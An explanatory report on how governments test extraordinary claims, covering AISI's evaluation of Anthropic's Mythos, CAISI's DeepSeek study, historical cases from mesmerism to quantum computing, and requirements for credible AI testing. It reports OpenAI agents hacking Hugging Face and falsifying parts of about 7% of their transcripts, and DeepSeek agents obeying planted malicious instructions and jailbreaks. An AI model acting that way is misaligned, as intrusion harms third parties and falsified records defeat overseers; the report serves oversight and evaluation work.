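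Some of the benchmarks came from AI companies, including Anthropic, so the index is not fully independent of the company making the claim. But much of the gain came from AISI's ranges and two new public benchmarks that were still hard enough to separate the leading models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also put exploitation first in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post from May. They wrote that the company had worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. That concern is narrower than the public message in April, when the number of flaws got most of the attention.

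The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Epoch AI's count of severe flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Nobody gave an older model the same budget and code, so the rise could mean that Mythos finds flaws other models miss, or that the organisations looked much harder than before, with up to $100 million of Anthropic's credits to spend.

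Anthropic's partners praised Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared it to an elite security researcher but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI warned that the partners had received free credits and weren't neutral.

XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos with a team of ten experts, came closest to a controlled comparison. The Decoder reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW called this "a major advance", but also found that a GPT-5.5 system with more time often did as well or better for less money. So Mythos found more flaws per token, but a defender or attacker with a fixed budget might gain little from it.

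The most sceptical account from someone with direct results came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he said he had signed a contract for access to the model but never received it. Someone who did have access scanned about 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After some hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts this bug as a fourth false alarm.) Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

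Stenberg was more positive about the rest of the report, which listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms. Curl was also an unusually hard target because the easy flaws were gone before Mythos started. Other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred repairs over the previous eight to ten months. A weak model would be expected to produce a short list, but so would a strong model searching very clean code. Running the older tools again on the same version of curl would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Stenberg noted that this was one program and that Mythos might do better on others.

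### Which parts of the claim held up?

Anthropic later published the results of a review of 1,752 flaws, rated high or critical in severity, that Mythos had found in open-source software. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be that severe. A total of thousands of severe flaws is therefore plausible, but many of the original ratings were too high.

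| Part of the claim | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos found severe flaws in major software | Confirmed | Maintainers repaired them, and experts could inspect the published examples |
| It found thousands | Probably true | Most of the reviewed flaws were real, though many were less severe than first rated |
| It was a leap in exploiting flaws | Confirmed | AISI's ranges and Epoch AI's index agree |
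| It was a leap in finding flaws | Unsupported | Nobody separated the model's skill from the extra money spent on searching |
| AI can outdo all but the most skilled humans | Unsupported | No public test set Mythos against a range of human experts on the same work |
| It would be dangerous in the wrong hands | Confirmed for weak targets, undetermined for strong ones | AISI's ranges had no active defences |

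None of these parts was refuted, but AISI's test was evidence against Newport's suggestion that Mythos was Opus 4.6 tuned for benchmarks. Mythos completed an attack that Opus 4.6 never had, on a network that AISI had built and ran itself. Anthropic would have found it hard to tune a model for that network.

AISI brought three things that the public argument lacked: access to Mythos, a difficult test that no AI company controlled, and results from rival models on the same test. Its second report also showed the difference between the checkpoints. But its published tests did not measure whether Mythos was better than older models at finding unknown flaws in real software, which was what most of the sceptics doubted. The best answers to that question came from Epoch AI, XBOW and Stenberg.

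### When the judge is a competitor's government

AISI was testing a product from a friendly country, and its government had no obvious stake in the result. CAISI was in a different position when it tested Chinese models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had become famous in January 2025 for R1, which seemed to rival the best American models at a fraction of the cost. CAISI disputed this reputation in an evaluation published on September 30, 2025.

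CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and it had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. One American model, GPT-5-mini, matched DeepSeek's performance at a 35% lower cost on average.

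The gaps in security were far larger. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that a third party had planted in their task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

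CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which exists partly to promote American business. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese company could fairly complain that its competitors' government had chosen both the tests and the models for comparison, then announced the winner.

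This conflict of interest is a reason to check the results, and outsiders could check many of them. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a laboratory in any country could repeat the public benchmarks and try the jailbreak, which outsiders could not do with Mythos. The private benchmark results are harder to trust because outsiders cannot see whether the tasks were fair.

The choice of comparison models matters more. R1's reputation came from comparisons with the American models of January 2025. CAISI compared DeepSeek with newer ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. The results were useful to someone choosing a model that autumn, but they could not show that the original claim had been wrong. The finding on cost likewise depended on one cheap American model that did not exist when R1 came out.

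CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged Kimi to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. This more balanced verdict suggests that the centre was willing to credit a competitor's progress, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

### A confirmation with secret evidence

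In December 2026 the US and British governments vouched for a discovery affecting encryption now in use, without publishing any test or naming the algorithms. The same week, on November 30, Anthropic had published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers studied that research and judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). They could not assess the secret discovery in the same way. Many people confused the two until Whitehouse, the British agency's technology chief, told journalists that they were "not in the same ballpark", as Martin reported. He would not say whether the secret discovery involved quantum computers.

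People outside government tried to work out the rest, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of their attempts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods behind today's web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that a common size of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be adequate for now.

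Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Schneier then heard from a source he trusted that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack needs less work than it should, even if the attack is still impractical. All these accounts could therefore be roughly right, but a bank deciding what to replace first could not tell whether they were.

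Whitehouse did not make public what his agency did after the Americans told it of the discovery, so it is unclear how much his confirmation added. His word "valid" was a second opinion only if British mathematicians checked the work themselves instead of relying on the American assessment. The companies' statement was not fully independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. They said they had found weaknesses separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but they did not say whether they had found the same ones.

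Trust in the source matters more when nobody can see the evidence, and Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at any future findings. If the report is right, the agency asking for trust would also control much of the research that could prove it wrong. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, would have been more credible, but it published only a short statement that seemed to deal with the lattice research. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST speaking publicly for the government.

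The confirmation was still useful. Organisations now knew the warning was more than a rumour, and for many that was enough, because they already had good reasons to move to newer encryption. Whitehouse kept Britain's 2030 deadline for the most important systems but said it was not optional. He also told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, since he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The confirmation was much less useful for decisions that depend on the details, such as whether RSA is a safe stopgap for a system that cannot move yet.

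Withholding the names of the algorithms was harder to justify than withholding the method, because Valsorda had a plausible guess at the names within about a day of the NSA's warning. The companies could also have published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did in April for the flaws Mythos had found. Hashes would have let cryptographers confirm later that the published work was the work the governments had vouched for, though they would not have shown that the mathematics was correct. The joint statement contained no hashes and gave no date for releasing the details.

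## How have governments tested extraordinary claims in other fields?

Governments were testing startling claims long before AI. Some of the best-recorded cases concern a healing force, a battery powder, a new kind of nuclear fusion and the quantum computers that several companies promise to build. The testers ranged from a royal commission to a military research agency, and they differed a good deal in how much they made public.

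### Animal magnetism, 1784

Franz Anton Mesmer, a German physician who moved from Vienna to Paris in 1778, said that an invisible fluid flowed through the body and that obstructions to its flow caused disease. He called the fluid's influence animal magnetism. He and his followers claimed to direct the fluid with their hands, iron rods and a large tub that patients sat around in groups. Many patients had convulsions, known as crises, which the magnetisers regarded as part of the cure.

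In March 1784 Louis XVI named four doctors from the Paris medical faculty to investigate Mesmer's claims about animal magnetism. Five members of the Academy of Sciences joined them, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and Benjamin Franklin, then the American envoy to France. Mesmer would not cooperate, so the commission examined the practice of his former pupil Charles Deslon, who did. Its findings appeared in English the next year as *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*.

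Mesmer had once proposed a trial of cures in which lots would decide which patients he treated and which went to ordinary doctors. The commission chose to test for the immediate physical effects the fluid was supposed to have, rather than for cures, because many patients recover without treatment. The commissioners had themselves magnetised every week and felt nothing they could attribute to the treatment.

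Some patients did react, so the commission tested whether the fluid or the patient's belief in it was the cause. In Franklin's garden at Passy, Deslon magnetised one apricot tree and brought a twelve-year-old boy he considered sensitive. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four other trees. He sweated and coughed at the first, and fainted at the fourth, about 24 feet from the magnetised tree. At Lavoisier's house they handed a woman several ordinary cups, and by the fourth she was in a crisis. She then drank calmly from a cup that Deslon had magnetised.

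Believing they were being magnetised was evidently enough to affect people, even when they were not. The commission also had a magnetiser work on a woman without her knowledge. He hid behind a paper screen and magnetised her for half an hour while she chatted cheerfully. When he came out and magnetised her openly, she was in convulsions within minutes.

Deslon replied that every tree holds some magnetism, and that his own presence in the garden had strengthened it. The commissioners answered that, if so, a sensitive person could not walk through a garden without risking convulsions. They concluded that there was no evidence of a fluid and that the effects came mainly from imagination, helped by touch and by patients imitating one another.

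The king had this report printed. The astronomer Jean Sylvain Bailly, another of the commissioners, also wrote a secret report for the king alone. It warned that long sessions of touching between male magnetisers and female patients could arouse the women and leave them open to abuse. The public report warned that repeated convulsions could do harm, but the government did not warn the women most at risk about abuse, and the secret report did not appear in print until 1800.

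The medical faculty ordered its members to renounce the practice. Mesmer objected that the commission had tested Deslon and not him. The botanist Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, who sat on a second royal commission, dissented because he had seen a few reactions that he could not attribute to imagination. Although the first commission had been right about the cause, many people had never cared much about it, and magnetisers carried on for decades. Nineteenth-century doctors eventually kept some of the effects, dropped the theory of a fluid and called the result hypnosis.

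### The battery additive AD-X2, 1948 to 1953

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder he said would prolong the life of car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal government's measurement laboratory, had tested battery additives for years without finding one that worked. The Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office asked the bureau to test AD-X2, according to NIST's *Standing Up for Scientific Integrity*. The bureau compared treated batteries with untreated ones and found no benefit.

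Ritchie had many satisfied customers and some allies in the Senate. A Senate committee had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run its own tests, which found some differences between treated and untreated batteries, and Ritchie's supporters took this as vindication. In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that cut off his company's mail. Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer who had just become secretary of commerce, had the order suspended. The bureau was part of his department, and in March he forced out its director, the physicist Allen Astin.

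Time's *The Alchemy of Batteries* reported that Weeks told senators the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective". He complained that it had ignored the market, where people kept buying the powder. He was partly right, since a laboratory result need not decide by itself whether a product may be sold. But customers' satisfaction was poor evidence of the powder's effect on batteries, because drivers who added it usually recharged the battery at the same time, and few had an untreated battery for comparison.

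Dozens of scientific organisations condemned the dismissal, according to the historian Joseph Martin, and Weeks soon backed down, letting Astin stay while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. On May 1, with his future still undecided, Astin defended the bureau's values before about 500 physicists, as described in APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). That autumn, the committee reported that the bureau's work was excellent and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

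Ritchie also fared well. The Post Office dropped its fraud order, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint against his company. The bureau's result could show that the powder was useless, but the agencies that had asked for the tests had to prove more than that.

A minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss the person responsible instead of refuting it. Weeks removed Astin without producing a better test of AD-X2, and no rule stopped him. Astin got his job back because an organised profession was willing to embarrass the government and other scientists could read and defend the test results. If the bureau had reported privately to Weeks, Astin's colleagues would have had much less to defend. The danger extends beyond dismissals, because a director who expects this treatment may soften a finding before any minister asks, without anyone protesting.

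The bureau is now NIST, the home of CAISI. Whatever protections its testers have today, it still belongs to the Department of Commerce.

### Cold fusion, 1989 and 2004

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said their cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, the world had a cheap new source of energy.

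The US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for an assessment of cold fusion in April 1989, and a panel of more than twenty scientists delivered it in November. The panel visited laboratories, including the one in Utah where the claim originated, and reviewed the results of groups that had tried to repeat the work, but did no experiments of its own. Some groups reported extra heat, many did not, and nobody could produce it on demand.

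The panel also looked for the products that fusion should leave. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either a neutron and helium-3 or a proton and tritium, in about equal numbers. ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), slides from the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, gives the energy released as 3.27 million electronvolts in the first case and 4.03 million in the second. At those energies, one watt of heat from these reactions would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone who stayed beside the cell. Experimenters found few or no neutrons.

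The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research* reported that a July draft of the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". The final report advised against special research centres but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments, and it did not say that cold fusion was impossible.

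The panel had good reason not to declare the effect impossible. The missing neutrons were strong evidence against ordinary fusion as the source of the heat. Supporters could still propose an unknown reaction that made heat without neutrons, but nobody had described one well enough to predict what a test should find. Supporters also said that the effect came and went for reasons they did not understand. As the panel pointed out in its preamble, they could then dismiss any careful experiment that found nothing as one of the times the effect had failed to appear, while a single valid success would be revolutionary. A panel in this position can say that the claimants have not made their case, which is all a government needs to know before it decides whether to build a research centre. To declare the effect impossible, the panel would have had to rule out every version of the experiment, including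 those nobody had tried.

An AI company whose model fails a test can likewise blame poor elicitation, but a tester can check this by letting the company show how it would run the model.

Some people thought the government had moved too soon. *Reading the ERAB report again*, a commentary on the panel's summary, suggests that the field should have had at least five years of normal research before an official board examined it. Waiting might have saved a few careers, but the secretary had to decide in 1989 whether to spend money.

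According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), a group of scientists asked the department in late 2003 to review the evidence again. The department gave the group's summary of the evidence to 18 reviewers, half of whom also heard presentations in person. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the extra heat was real. Two-thirds found no conclusive evidence of nuclear reactions, and only one was fully convinced. The department said that the conclusions were much the same as in 1989, although the instruments for measuring heat had improved. The reviewers again favoured funding good individual proposals. In 2023, long after most physicists had stopped paying attention, ARPA-E put up to $10 million into eight projects.

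### DARPA's quantum computers, 2024 to now

Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines could. Existing ones are too small and error-prone to be very useful, but several companies say they will have a useful one within a few years. In July 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) to find out whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033. DARPA counts a machine as useful if the value of its computing exceeds its cost.

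The claim is a forecast that DARPA can't test directly before 2033, so it tests the design first, then the plan for building it, and finally the parts and prototypes. DARPA's call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), describes these stages.

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Expected length | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the company's concept for a useful machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
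| B | The research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the company can build the machine as designed and it works as intended, including tests of hardware | About 36 months | $300 million |

Companies, including foreign ones, apply voluntarily by sending DARPA a short description. Those it invites then write a full proposal and give a one-hour presentation, followed by up to two hours of questions. In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year cannot exceed half of what the company spends on developing the machine, so the company must also spend its own money.

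In return, DARPA's testers see data that outsiders do not. By early 2025, more than 50 experts from places such as the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories had examined the first two designs, according to Defense News' *DARPA continues quest to validate quantum computing utility* (2025). DARPA makes testers sign agreements on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and an organisation that helps with the testing may have to give up its chance to compete.

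On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, the final stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached it through an earlier pilot programme. Seven companies were in Stage B and two, including Google, were in Stage A. All six companies in Stage C are still being tested. DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, although Joe Altepeter, who first ran the programme, had not expected any to reach Stage C.

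DARPA publishes very little of the evidence behind these decisions. It names the companies in each stage, shares its findings with other parts of the US government and keeps the proposals private. Companies may publish their own data. DARPA's public list leaves out any company that has finished one stage and is waiting for its next contract, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether an absent company has failed.

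Because they have so little other information, people treat promotion as a verdict. IonQ's chief executive called promotion "a significant vote of confidence", and IBM's head of research said it "validates the strength" of the company's approach, according to *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026).

In June 2026 the journal *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, who argued that Microsoft had not shown that its central component, the topological qubit, exists. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and Microsoft says its kind will make far fewer errors than others. Legg reported coding errors in the company's analysis and said the signals might be noise. Microsoft published a rebuttal alongside the critique. Its quantum hardware chief, Chetan Nayak, also cited DARPA's decision to advance the company after studying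 its public and proprietary results, according to Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*.

PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, an analysis by the consultant Marin Ivezic, calls this defence a category error, because being admitted to an evaluation is not the same as passing it. DARPA may have seen convincing private data, or it may have promoted Microsoft because the approach would be valuable enough, if it worked, to justify testing a long shot. Outsiders can't tell which, so the evaluation added almost nothing to the argument about the physics. Ivezic suggests that DARPA explain more clearly what Stage C means. It could also publish a short statement with each promotion, listing what its testers had confirmed and what they had yet to test, without revealing trade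 secrets.

A company can recover from a bad result. DARPA dropped Atom Computing from the pilot in early 2024, but the company applied again and was among those promoted in October. Keeping a rejection private probably makes recovery easier, but it also keeps investors from learning about the rejection.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Who chose the claim? | Who had access? | How blind was the test? | Did the verdict settle the dispute? |
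|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal magnetism | The king | The commission, through Deslon | Patients wore blindfolds or did not know when the magnetiser was at work | Mostly, as to the fluid; the practice survived |
| AD-X2 | Two federal agencies | Anyone who bought the powder | The bureau had untreated batteries for comparison, and a battery has no expectations | Among scientists, yes; sales continued |
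| Cold fusion | The energy secretary in 1989; supporters in 2004 | Any laboratory with the equipment | Not blind; the panels judged other people's experiments | For most physicists, though a few still work on it |
| Quantum computers | Companies apply and DARPA selects | DARPA's testers, under contract | Not blind | Not yet |

The commission of 1784 ran the best and cheapest test. It changed one thing at a time, which nobody did for Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Blindfolding the patients mattered because their expectations could also have explained the results. In the two physics cases, the main risk was a faulty instrument or a poor design, so the testers needed good measurements and access to the details more than blinding.

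Who chooses the claims to be tested also affects what a government can learn. DARPA evaluates only companies that volunteer, so a company that can't support its claims can stay away. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, did not need Ritchie's agreement to ask for a test.

None of these cases is a close match for AI. The powder that the bureau tested was much the same product throughout the dispute, so a result from 1950 still applied in 1953. AISI's first report on Mythos, by contrast, was out of date on the day it appeared. The royal commission took five months and the first cold fusion panel about seven. QBI's three stages should take about four and a half years, which is reasonable for machines that take years to build but too slow for a model that its maker will replace by the autumn. An AI tester could save some time by preparing tests before anyone makes a claim. It can also run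 the same task hundreds of times in a day, whereas a palladium cell might need weeks of charging before any effect could appear.

Access is harder to fix. When Mesmer refused to help, the commission went to Deslon, who knew the method. Laboratories around the world could buy palladium to test cold fusion. If Anthropic had refused to let AISI test Mythos, AISI could not have legitimately obtained it from anyone else, though this problem doesn't arise with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. QBI faces the most similar problem, since quantum companies also keep their best evidence to themselves. DARPA gets access by offering them up to $300 million and an expert second opinion. That is a lot of money to a quantum start-up, but it is probably not enough to persuade a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres to give access to a model it would rather keep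 private.

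## What does a credible test require?

A company that agrees to a government test can still shape the result, because it decides which version of the model to hand over, how long the testers have it and what else they may see. A public verifier needs to settle these terms before it starts. Private evaluators have most of the experience so far, and they negotiate with the companies one model at a time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current practice and found that outside testers often get limited access, limited information and little time.

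### The version that the claim is about

The verifier has to test the specific checkpoint that the claim is about. A product name is not enough to identify it, as the confusion over Mythos showed. A company could prevent such confusion by publishing a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. An inspector on the company's premises could then confirm that the announced, tested and sold models were the same.

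Charnock and colleagues point out that the software around a model, which feeds it instructions and lets it use tools, can change its results significantly. As well as the weights, testers therefore need the company's standing instructions to the model, a list of its tools and the settings it uses to generate text.

If testing takes place before release, the company may keep changing the model while the testers work. The testers could start on an early checkpoint and repeat the hardest tasks on the final one. The company should also keep the tested version available afterwards so that others can repeat the experiments.

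### With safeguards and without

If a model fails a dangerous task with its safeguards on, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards worked. Testers therefore need both the product on sale and a version that has no filters and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish only results with safeguards on, which make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

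A credible test requires more than switching off the safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for "appropriate" access, without defining it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which they think correspond to the code's standards.

| Level | What the tester gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send prompts and read the answers; learns basic facts about the training and the company's own tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
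| Grey-box | Can also see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further; learns the company's test methods and sample sizes | A large jump in ability |
| White-box | Can see and alter all of its internal activity; reads the company's full test reports | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Under this scheme, a dramatic claim would often justify white-box access, because it is usually a claim of a step change in capability. Companies have reason to resist, because even grey-box access can let a tester work out a model's size and design, and a tester's collection of successful jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers accounts that expire.

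### The company's own records

Outside testers see a model for days or weeks, while its developer may have watched it for months. The developer can help by sharing its records. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Full reports and transcripts would be more useful than such a statement because they would let the tester judge how good the company's tests were.

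Several leading companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. Even with access, a tester who reads only what the company selects may learn little beyond what the company wanted to tell.

One investigation shows how testers can check whether a company has given them complete records. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI examining what its AI agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they reported that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI gave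 them a broader set of 1,196. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and traced them back to the transcripts. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

This check made the access much more useful, because the investigators no longer had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had nearly everything. However, most transcripts were missing small pieces, and METR estimated that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsification METR found was minor and easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed other cases.

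### Money, people, premises and time

UK AISI is the better funded of the two main government testers. DSIT, the British ministry it belongs to, lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. Spread over four years, this would raise the annual budget by half. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

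CAISI has far less funding. NIST (2026) put it at $11 million and proposed raising it to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for the work. In November, ABC News described the centre as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader.

Computing alone can use up an annual budget of $11 million. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens on the Hugging Face investigation. At that price, 27 investigations a year would leave almost nothing for salaries. METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepted these tokens free from OpenAI, the company under investigation.

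METR needed so many tokens because it used AI models to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens each, far too much for three people to read. The models made errors that METR thought a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One error left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that METR was also using a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR saw no sign that its AI readers had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A rival company's model could have read the transcripts as well, though OpenAI might well have refused to show its records to a competitor's system.

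More staff would reduce this dependence on AI, but they need expertise in the subject being tested. To build its simulated company networks, AISI needed people who knew how real networks fail and how long an expert would take to break into them. A test of biological knowledge needs biologists who can tell a workable answer from one that only sounds right.

Secure premises protect the company's model and any dangerous material that the test produces. Other industries already let outside inspectors read sensitive documents in supervised rooms. The testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can see every question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this need for secrecy on both sides the problem of mutual privacy. A test of hacking ability also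 needs a network that the model can't leave, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The EU's code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tests and can't repeat the ones that go wrong. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access to test rigorously.

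More time also lets testers correct their misunderstandings. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of an agent.

### The right to publish

Findings that a tester can't publish may still be useful to a minister, but nobody else can rely on them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, and says that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings.

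METR had weaker terms. It could describe the scope and conditions of its investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

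METR showed some independence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* by publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI and marking places where text was missing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could call the report independent "in any sense". But readers have to trust METR's judgment about whether the missing text mattered, and METR has to hope for another invitation, which a verifier with a legal right of access would not need.

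Governments can also silence their own testers. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to the White House. The voluntary testing framework that CBS News reported on was secret, so outsiders could not learn how much access or time companies had agreed to give.

### What ten attempts can show

AISI gave each model ten attempts at each simulated network, which is too few to measure a success rate with any precision. If a model succeeds with a fixed probability p and its attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, which drops to 2.5% when p is about 31%. By the usual 95% standard, ten failures are therefore compatible with any true success rate from zero to about 31%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

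If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Statisticians call this range an exact 95% confidence interval, and more attempts make it narrower.

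| Attempts | True rate if 30% succeed | True rate if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 0 to 31% |
| 50 | 18% to 45% | 0 to 7% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 0 to 4% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 0 to 0.4% |

Where some attempts succeed, it takes roughly four times as many to halve the range.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. On AISI's corporate network, the earlier Mythos checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test), so these scores alone don't show that the newer one was better. With 30 attempts each, 9 successes against 18 would be reasonably good evidence (p ≈ 0.04). An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would require 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint.

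The industrial network gives somewhat better evidence. The newer checkpoint succeeded there in three of ten attempts and the earlier one in none, which could still be luck (p ≈ 0.21). Two other models also failed every attempt. If they are grouped with the earlier checkpoint, the comparison is three successes in ten against none in 30, which is much less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). But this calculation pools three different models after the results were known, so it is suggestive at best.

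A precise estimate requires many attempts, which can use a lot of tokens. If each attempt used the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in its first test, 100 attempts by each of four models would take 40 billion tokens. A tester can get more information from each attempt by recording how many steps the model completed. Grey-box access also reduces the number of samples needed, because it lets the tester see the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

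A government doesn't always need a precise figure for a model's success rate. Even if the true rate is only 7%, an attacker who can try 20 times has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Errors that more attempts won't fix

The intervals allow only for luck. A thousand attempts with bad instructions will give a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.

A model may fail a test because the tester didn't draw out all it can do. Apart from small samples, this weak elicitation is the main reason a failure is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. AISI's scores were still rising at the token limit, so they are best read as minimums. A tester can let the developer show how it would run the model, and can also train the model further on the task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. If the model still fails after both, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the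 ability.

Leaked test questions push scores the other way, so the tester should write new ones for each test and keep them private.

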